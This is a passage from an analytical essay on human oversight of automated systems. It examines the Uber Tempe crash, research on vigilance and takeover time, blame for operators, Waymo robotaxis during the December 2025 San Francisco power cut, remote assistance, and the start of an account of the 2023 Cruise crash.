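| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
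| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
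| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators said they encountered them routinely. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

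With 1.2 seconds left, only hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second before braking in such cases, because its engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. When it ended, braking within Uber's limit could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard merely to soften an impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

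The suppression worked as Uber had designed it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that many accidents happen while everything in a system works as intended.

The Volvo also came with a collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's modification switched them off whenever the driving software was on, leaving their work to the human operator. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. The Volvo system could probably have saved Herzberg. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of her walk, the factory brakes avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below ten miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain gave similar results.

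### The operator and the missing second person

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. The NTSB used footage from the car's inward-facing camera to calculate that she looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again six seconds before the impact, shortly before the radar first detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but it showed no input at the time.

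An attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was 243 feet ahead in the next lane and in plain view under the street lights. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

The operator could react quickly when she was warned. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If it had alerted her when the radar first detected Herzberg, and she had reacted as fast and braked fully, she could have stopped in time. But the software did not predict a collision until much later. Volvo's own warning would have sounded only 2.5 seconds before impact, less time than she had needed to take control earlier. Automatic brakes were therefore better protection against this accident than any warning to a distracted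 person.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Cruise, General Motors' self-driving affiliate, still used two. A second person could have kept the records while the first watched the road, and might well have objected to the phone. After the change, one operator had to do both jobs with nobody else in the car to check on her.

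Managers rarely checked the recordings from the inward-facing camera, and usually did so after somebody reported a colleague. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, retrained nine of them and dismissed the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Her file showed three weeks of training, no reprimands and an award for good performance.

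The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. She had completed the same loop 73 times under the software's control. Uber's rules allowed up to four and a half hours of driving between breaks, so the company expected a lone operator to stay ready for hours for an emergency that almost never came. She could have left her phone alone and stopped the car that night, but staying that attentive on every shift is much harder. Uber had assigned operators that duty without checking whether they were performing it.

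### What experiments show about watching

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention goes back to wartime research for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular steps, and to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice as far. He reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour, about one in four in the second, and only slightly more after that.

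The volunteers missed only a quarter of the jumps, but that miss rate would be unacceptable in a car. The decline does not explain the operator's behaviour in Tempe, because her phone was streaming before she reached the public road.

Experiments on complacency are closer to the Tempe operator's situation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers a simple flight simulation. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability was constant, and about four fifths when it varied. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges did well. People therefore seem to monitor automation poorly when its reliability is constant and they have something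 else to attend to. Both conditions hold for an operator with a tablet or phone to look at in a car that drives the same loop without trouble.

### What experiments show about taking over

Pilots' manual flying skills seem to last better than Bainbridge feared. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

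The sample of 16 pilots is small, but the pattern partly fits Air France 447, where the crew failed to recognise what the instruments showed. It fits less well with the flying pilot's large stick movements, which were poor handling. However, he was hand-flying in thin air at 35,000 feet, which airline pilots rarely do.

Many more researchers have studied drivers. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. On average, drivers took a little under three seconds to respond, about as long as the Tempe operator took when the software alerted her. They were slower if they were holding a phone or another device or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent.

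Averages like this are of limited use to a designer, who has to plan for slow drivers as well as typical ones. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 people in a simulator take back control without time pressure, sometimes while they were reading. They took from about two seconds to nearly 26 seconds.

Another problem is that these studies normally stop timing when the driver first brakes, steers or takes hold of the wheel, and a driver can do any of these without understanding what is happening. The pilot flying Air France 447 would have scored very well on this measure, since he announced that he had the controls almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected.

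Johnsen and Park (2025) write in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. They drew on published research, expert interviews and accident cases, mainly from transport and the oil and gas industry, and did not time anyone in an experiment. Ten minutes is therefore a rough estimate, and some emergencies are much simpler than others. But it is more than twice the time the crew of Air France 447 had, and about a hundred times the time between the first detection of Herzberg and the impact.

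### Training and earlier warnings

Practice helps, but it can prepare pilots mainly for the test. If the instructor always announces a stall beforehand, pilots don't practise noticing one. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), eighteen airline pilots faced emergencies in a simulator, including a stall, first in the form familiar from their training and then unexpectedly. They handled the familiar versions well but were slower and less consistent when the same events came as a surprise.

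Airlines can make simulator sessions less predictable, which seems a better remedy than adding hours. Practice also helps drivers. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, people who had already taken over once in an experiment were quicker the next time. But a driver whose car works properly might go years before a first takeover, which would probably happen on a real road.

Earlier warnings improve the quality of drivers' responses more than their speed. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) warned drivers in a simulator five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse. The extra two seconds gave the others time to look around before acting. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster to a sound or a vibration than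 to a visual warning alone.

All this assumes that the automation can detect that it needs help early enough to warn someone. A self-driving car can usually do so when it approaches the edge of its mapped area, and Uber's software gave an advance alert in that situation. But a system that misclassifies a pedestrian does not detect its error, so the operator in Tempe had to watch the road herself.

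Johnsen and Park put training near the bottom of their list of remedies, following a standard ranking in occupational safety that starts with removing the hazard, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as alarms, then procedures and training. Uber's changes after the crash mostly followed this order. It moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's brakes could stay on, stopped suppressing the brakes in emergencies, and programmed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's estimate of its own product, but all these changes reduce how often a person has to intervene to prevent a crash.

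### Blame for the person at the controls

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, as well as Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The board does not decide legal fault, and American law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

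In 2019 prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide and in 2023 pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues regret the settlement because it meant no court examined the company's civil liability for the crash.

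In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can end up absorbing the blame for outcomes of this kind, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She named the idea after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. These operators had only limited control over what happened, but they were the last people to touch the controls. Air France 447 is one of her examples. Ryan and colleagues' "liability sink" is much the same idea.

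The idea fits the Air France copilots fairly well. They made serious mistakes, but others had left them with unreliable probes, too little training and a warning that stopped at the wrong time. It only partly fits the Tempe operator. She had enough control to stop the car and broke a clear rule that she could easily have kept, so some of the blame was hers. She was convicted of a crime, and the unfairness is that no one else was, even though Uber had disabled the factory-fitted automatic braking, withdrawn the second operator and barely supervised the one who remained.

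Other philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible for what machines do. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if that person could know what it would do and had enough control over it. Machines that learn after they leave the factory can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the user could predict. In those cases, he thought, neither may deserve the blame, which leaves a gap that society's usual ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

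Daniel Tigard denies this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices. We can judge what an action reveals about someone, ask them to explain themselves, or make them face consequences, and one may be appropriate where another is not. A company that could not have predicted a particular error can still have to explain why it put the machine on the road, and to change the machine. This seems right, but Matthias could reply that a company's explanation is a poor substitute when people want to know who deserves blame for a death. Tigard's answer to that is less convincing.

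Tempe is a weak example of Matthias's gap. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but people at Uber chose to discard the earlier positions, suppress the brakes and use one operator, and they could have foreseen the risks. The harder problem is that so many people took part, which Ryan and colleagues call the "problem of many hands", a term from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Public documents do not name the individuals who made each decision, so Ryan and colleagues can assign moral responsibility only to the company as a whole.

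### Measuring how much a person contributes

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to put a number on causal responsibility, meaning how much a person actually contributes to an outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and a choice between two equally likely outcomes has an entropy of one bit. Their measure is

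Responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action that the person and the machine finally take, and Y is everything the automation has measured, calculated and recommended. H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known, which the model attributes to the person. The score is zero if the automation's output completely determines the action, and one if the action does not depend on the automation.

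Suppose a system recommends "brake" or "carry on" equally often, and the operator does the opposite in 5 per cent of cases, whichever it recommends. The two final actions are still equally likely, so H(Z) is one bit. Given the recommendation, the action has a 95 per cent chance of matching it and a 5 per cent chance of not matching. The remaining uncertainty is therefore

H(Z | Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

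Dividing by one leaves 0.29. This may look high for somebody who follows the system 19 times out of 20, but entropy rises steeply with the first few departures. The same calculation for other rates gives these scores:

| Share of cases in which the operator departs from the recommendation | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to a person. They assumed the person was rational, knew how good the automation was, and had some independent information. The person's score fell below 20 per cent when the automation was more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when it was three times as good. Under these assumptions, it made no difference whether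 the person had to approve each attack or could only veto it. They concluded that keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because someone may have the final decision and still have almost no influence on it.

The same group applied the model at a cheese factory in Israel. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied an alarm that tells an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for washing. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of the 30 tanks sets off the alarm while the tank is still full. If the operator believes the alarm, he pumps detergent into the milk.

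Even so, 99.975 per cent of the alarms were correct, whereas operators estimated that they remembered a tank's contents correctly about 90 per cent of the time. When an operator suspected a false alarm, the chance that the tank was empty was still 99.8 per cent. Washing it without checking had an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for going to look. The best policy was therefore always to obey the alarm, which makes the operator's score zero. But when the researchers described an incident in which an operator had obeyed a false alarm and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, the shift supervisor, two managers and a production worker put most or all of the responsibility on him. Of the people they asked, only the control-room operator disagreed.

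Answers from five people in one factory are weak evidence, though they are what Elish would expect. The supervisor also had a point, because in the story the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called him. The calculation allowed only two choices, washing the tank or climbing up to look inside. A quick call would have been much easier than the climb, so a score of zero depends on which actions the modeller includes.

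The measure also treats good and bad departures from the recommendation alike. An operator who ignores the recommendation at random in 5 per cent of cases scores the same 0.29 as one who overrides it only when it is wrong, and an operator who tosses a coin every time gets the maximum score. An operator who always does the opposite scores zero, because the recommendation then predicts the action perfectly. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model ignores time, so the score does not reflect whether an operator had ten minutes to act or a fifth of a second. The measure also averages over all situations, although a fallback is there for the rare ones, so a pilot who intervenes once in a career and saves everyone on board would score almost nothing.

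A low score can mean either that the person could not have changed the outcome or that she did not try. A score based on what operators actually did would be zero both for someone who watched television and never touched the wheel and for the cheese-factory operator who sensibly obeyed his alarm. The model is therefore more useful to a designer than to a court. A designer can calculate beforehand how much an attentive, competent person could add, and should not count that person as a safeguard if the answer is close to zero.

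## Robotaxis in power cuts and at emergency scenes

Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, the robotaxis that now carry paying passengers in American cities have no operator in the driver's seat. If one gets stuck, help has to come from a remote worker, a company employee who drives out to it, or the nearest police officer or firefighter. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Robotaxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone out, and some of the company's cars blocked firefighters and an ambulance that day.

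### Traffic lights in place of police officers

Traffic lights replaced the police officers who directed traffic by hand at busy American junctions in the early twentieth century. When Cleveland, Ohio, installed electric signals in 1914, an officer still switched them from a roadside booth. Automatic timers spread in the 1920s, and most junctions then needed no officer.

A traffic-light timer lets each stream of traffic through in turn, all night without a break. The police officer it replaced also held traffic back for ambulances, sent cars round broken-down lorries and helped people who could not cross alone. Engineers later added buttons for pedestrians and, at some junctions, receivers that give fire engines a green light. The remaining duties passed to drivers, or to officers who come when called.

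California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs them otherwise. An officer can see hazards that a signal's timer doesn't account for, such as a fire hose lying across the road.

When traffic lights are dark, a driver in California must stop and may go on only when it is safe. In practice drivers treat the junction as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking turns. They therefore take over the duty of deciding who goes first, but unlike the lorry driver at Hixon, they can read the rule in the handbook they study for their licence. This works tolerably in light traffic, but it is slow in heavy traffic, and police officers have to go back to directing cars by hand, as they did in San Francisco that Saturday.

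### The power cut of December 2025

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes the software asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution when it first put cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

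Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for robotaxi services. The city's transport agency answered two weeks later on behalf of the police, the fire department and the emergency managers, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

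| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car to let other crews in |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
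| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ring Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire; ten minutes later one is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of robotaxi trouble than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a fairly small team can respond promptly. During the power cut, many cars needed help at once for the same reason. In these conditions, the queue grows quickly even if the team is only slightly too small. If ten workers can each answer one request a minute and twelve requests arrive every minute, 120 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait 12 minutes. Stationary cars also hold up the traffic behind them, which can leave more robotaxis needing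 help.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or the number of people answering them. The power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which could also have delayed some answers. In its filing, Waymo blames the delays only on the volume of requests.

The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" whenever a robotaxi stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area. It claimed at a hearing in early January that the figure was confidential, but then released it voluntarily. One car could account for several stops. A summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, gives the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which cannot be right if only 829 were there. Waymo also points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals,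 since a car stuck in an ordinary jam could be counted too.

More than 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which SFCTA counted at least 63. Waymo knew of two cars that police or firefighters had moved, whereas the city's records showed at least four. The counts may differ only because of who recorded the moves, since responders have more urgent work than logging robotaxis during an emergency.

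The city found 42 reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport, and one vehicle was held up for 41 minutes. The totals are rough because, as SFMTA acknowledges, its records were not designed for studying robotaxis and the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut. The dispatchers' phone records are better evidence and the most worrying part of the filing.

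Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers rang Waymo's hotline for the emergency services 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Like the controllers in Karlsruhe who could not reach Zurich, the dispatchers had noticed the danger but could not get through to the people able to deal with it. They were also handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than usual. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo directly. The company had had six months' warning, because he had also had to contact it in June 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

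Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March, the company described further changes, including more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

These changes should help in the next power cut. An earthquake would be harder, because it could knock out the traffic signals, the phone network and some of the roads at once. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote worker who deals with each car separately may be unable to clear the jam. San Francisco wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets and rehearse them with the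 city. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. That is hard to accept, because one of Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes that day.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere sends advice or instructions to a vehicle that still drives itself. In remote driving, that person steers, accelerates and brakes. Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask which they used, and his office published the findings the next month in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

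Most companies said their remote workers gave only advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the senator that its specialists cannot drive a lorry remotely. They might explain an unusual road closure, but the software acts on their suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Tesla was the exception, as its workers may take direct control as a last resort, at up to ten miles an hour. According to the letter quoted by Futurism, they do this to move a vehicle that "may be in a compromising position".

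Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. They respond only to requests and do not watch the cars continuously. About half of the workforce is in the Philippines and needs a local driving licence rather than an American one. A separate team in the United States handles crashes and talks to the emergency services. This team can move a stopped car forward at two miles an hour to clear a lane, but Waymo said it had never done so in commercial service, according to *Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving*.

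Whether one worker for 43 cars is enough depends on how often the cars need help. If each car needs one minute of help a day, the worker has less than an hour's work. None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often their cars need help. Tesla called the figure a trade secret, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that companies' numbers were not comparable and could mislead. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the companies keep quiet because the answer would show how limited the technology is. She may be right, but the refusals alone do not prove it. Without the figure, a city cannot work out for itself how many cars the workers could handle in an emergency.

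Most of the companies that gave Markey's staff figures on network delay reported that a signal took 100 to 300 milliseconds on average to travel one way. Waymo's took 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from overseas. The staff's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 miles an hour travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds, so the delay matters a great deal to someone steering it, but much less to someone advising a car that has already stopped. In San Francisco, the cars lost far more time waiting for a free worker than they could have lost to a slow connection.

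The companies also stressed that their software can reject bad advice, but it does not always do so. According to Markey's report, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. At a dark junction, a car that has asked for confirmation stays where it is until someone replies. "Advice" is a rather weak word for a reply when the car can't move without it. If the reply is wrong, the worker is causally responsible for what follows and could easily become another of the liability sinks that Ryan and colleagues describe.

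Aurora told the senator that if nobody answers, its lorry will perform a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Several other companies described a similar fallback. This works well where there is a hard shoulder to stop on. Stopping in the middle of a city junction may keep a car's own passengers out of a collision, but it can block the road for everyone else.

The remote workers' duty was clear enough by Porter and colleagues' tests, and on most days they could carry it out. On 20 December they could not, because too many robotaxis needed their help at once.

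### Police officers and firefighters as drivers

On 30 August 2025 a grass fire closed Interstate 280 at Woodside, south of San Francisco, and highway patrol officers led stranded drivers the wrong way along the road to an exit. Human drivers could follow the officers' directions, but an officer had to take over a stranded Waymo car, as The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025) reported. Software that refuses to drive the wrong way on a highway is normally right, but this was a rare case where it mattered that the law puts an officer's directions above road signs.

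After Waymo's remote staff tried and failed to free a stuck robotaxi, an employee called 911 and asked for officers to drive it away and find transport for the passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which responders had taken control of Waymo cars and moved them out of traffic.

According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way first approach it and try to direct it with hand signals. If this fails, they speak to the company through a microphone and speaker on the outside of the car. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it. Each step is reasonable, but the time spent on the car takes a firefighter away from the fire, whereas a human driver would have moved as soon as someone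 shouted.

Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency responders to deal with its cars. The training is useful because responders need to know how to get into the cars, but it also better prepares them for a duty that nobody asked them to accept. Porter and colleagues would object that this duty conflicts with responders' existing ones.

The city made this objection formally on 2 March 2026, when a committee of its Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, complained that responders were providing roadside assistance for the cars. According to Futurism's report of her evidence, police officers at at least four junctions had dealt with stuck Waymos by phoning the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves.

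Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed that it relied too much on responders to move its cars. A Waymo help page told riders that the company's own roadside staff would arrive "within a few minutes". But Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked the roads, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have enough of them to respond faster. Without those answers, the city has no good way to judge whether its officers will have to move the cars again.

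The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, took up the complaint in a letter of 8 July to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that a vehicle that could not deal safely with responders was "a danger to the general public".

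Morrison argued that emergency scenes are a normal part of driving, though companies often call them edge cases, meaning events so rare that a designer can be forgiven for missing them. He said a car that cannot recognise an emergency scene has a "functional insufficiency", meaning it is not good enough at its job. This seems right, since police officers' signals have overridden traffic lights for about as long as traffic lights have existed. But his letter named no company, gave no number of incidents and set no standard for a car to meet. He asked developers to concentrate on the problem, promised meetings by the end of the month and warned of enforcement. He also noted that a human driver who obstructs responders can be fined or jailed, but did not say who would be prosecuted if a driverless car obstructed them.

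### Cars without a steering wheel

Police officers and firefighters could drive the stranded Waymos away because the cars still had steering wheels and pedals. Tesla has designed its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, without either. An officer who finds one blocking the entrance to a fire station will not be able to drive it away and will have to wait for the company or a tow truck. Commenters in the California proceeding have raised the same worry about purpose-built robotaxis in general, especially in a large disaster.

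Tesla's remote driving is a partial solution because a worker who can drive the car at ten miles an hour could move it out of a fire engine's way faster than a tow truck could. But this requires a working phone network, an available worker and someone at Tesla to answer the phone, and San Francisco's dispatchers could not count on any of these on 20 December.

When the CPUC asked about the risks of purpose-built cars, Waymo replied that new rules were unnecessary and that each company should address the risks of its own design in its passenger safety plan. That may be adequate for passengers, but not for firefighters outside the car. Meanwhile, federal policy is making unusual designs easier to approve. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the press release that came with Morrison's letter, lists planned changes to the standards for brakes, mirrors and other equipment.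 After those changes, companies may no longer need an exemption for each vehicle.

### Sleeping passengers

The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was taking a robotaxi home late at night from a friend's birthday party. He woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door and asking if he was all right.

A taxi driver whose passenger has fallen asleep will speak to him, then perhaps shake him by the shoulder. Within half a minute or so the driver usually knows whether the passenger is asleep, drunk or ill, though he probably doesn't think of this as a safety check. The operator of an unattended metro has to check the train for passengers before it goes to the depot, and staff can walk through it. A robotaxi's remote worker can speak to the passenger and may be able to see him, but cannot touch him. If the passenger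 doesn't respond, the worker cannot easily tell whether he is sleeping heavily or has taken an overdose.

Calling 911 is then defensible, because a needless visit from the fire brigade is much better than a death in the back seat. But it sends an emergency crew to wake a passenger, which used to take a taxi driver half a minute. If this happens often, a company could send its own roadside staff first when there is no sign of illness, or make the car better at waking people. The right balance depends on how many of these calls are real emergencies.

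Waymo told the CPUC that its support team contacts riders when the software detects an interrupted trip, and that riders can reach the team through the car's screen or the app. If a car cannot continue, riders should stay seated and belted, though they may leave if they think it best. California already requires companies to explain in a passenger safety plan how they will minimise risks to riders, as CPUC (2026) reminded Waymo in August. The commission had also asked whether it should set a maximum time for a support worker to reach a passenger. Waymo opposed this, arguing that staffing needs will change as fleets grow and the cars improve, and that there was no sign that customers generally waited too long. A response-time rule would matter most on a day like 20 December, though Waymo may be right about waits on an average day.

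When the commission asked about strangers sharing a driverless car, Waymo conceded that the lack of a driver might lead passengers to behave badly towards each other. It added that nobody knows how much a driver deters this compared with cameras and a quick way to call for help, and that drivers themselves sometimes endanger passengers. A woman travelling alone at night may well prefer a car without a driver.

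### Crash rates

The best argument for robotaxis is that they seem to crash less. The most detailed study, by Waymo's own researchers, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's driverless cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes causing a serious injury or worse, and far fewer causing less serious injuries.

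The paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. But its authors worked for Waymo, and they had to use police records, which miss many minor collisions, to estimate how often human drivers crash. Serious crashes are also rare enough that a few more would noticeably change the percentage. The data end in January 2025, when the fleet was smaller and operated in fewer places, so the result may not apply to new cities or motorways.

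Deaths are harder still to compare. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles. Waymo said in February 2026 that its cars drove more than four million miles a week, or roughly 200 million a year. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about two or three deaths over that distance, and probably fewer on slow city streets. A clear difference will take several years of driving to show.

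The result also applies only to Waymo, not to robotaxis in general. Futurism has reported that Tesla's robotaxis crash far more often than human drivers. Such press estimates usually compare federal crash reports from a small fleet with human averages, and companies have to report minor collisions that many drivers would never report. The estimates are weak evidence of how dangerous Tesla's robotaxis are, but they are a good reason not to assume that every company's cars are as safe as Waymo's.

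If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, its cars prevent many injuries, and a city would probably be wrong to ban them because of one bad Saturday. But crash statistics leave out most of what went wrong that day. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything has not had a crash, so any harm to the patient will not appear in its safety record. Waymo could also employ more people to answer the phone, so that dispatchers aren't kept on hold, without raising its crash rate.

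## How laws reassign a driver's duties

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars caused trouble mostly by standing still. Two years earlier, a San Francisco robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then started driving again with her underneath. A driver who hits someone has several legal duties besides stopping, but this car had no driver, and it was unclear who should carry out the others. Britain, Germany, California and Texas now have laws that divide a driver's duties among companies, remote workers and, in some cars, the person in the driving seat.

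### The Cruise crash

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what followed from an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned. After the light turned green, a pedestrian stepped on to the crossing at the far side of the junction, against her signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds she spent in its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

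The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour, and its driver fled. The collision sent her into the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet in front of it. The car could still have avoided her by braking at once, but it hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again towards the side of the road. It dragged her 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, until its software detected a slipping wheel and stopped it with a tyre on her leg. If the software hadn't detected the slip, the car might have gone on for 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

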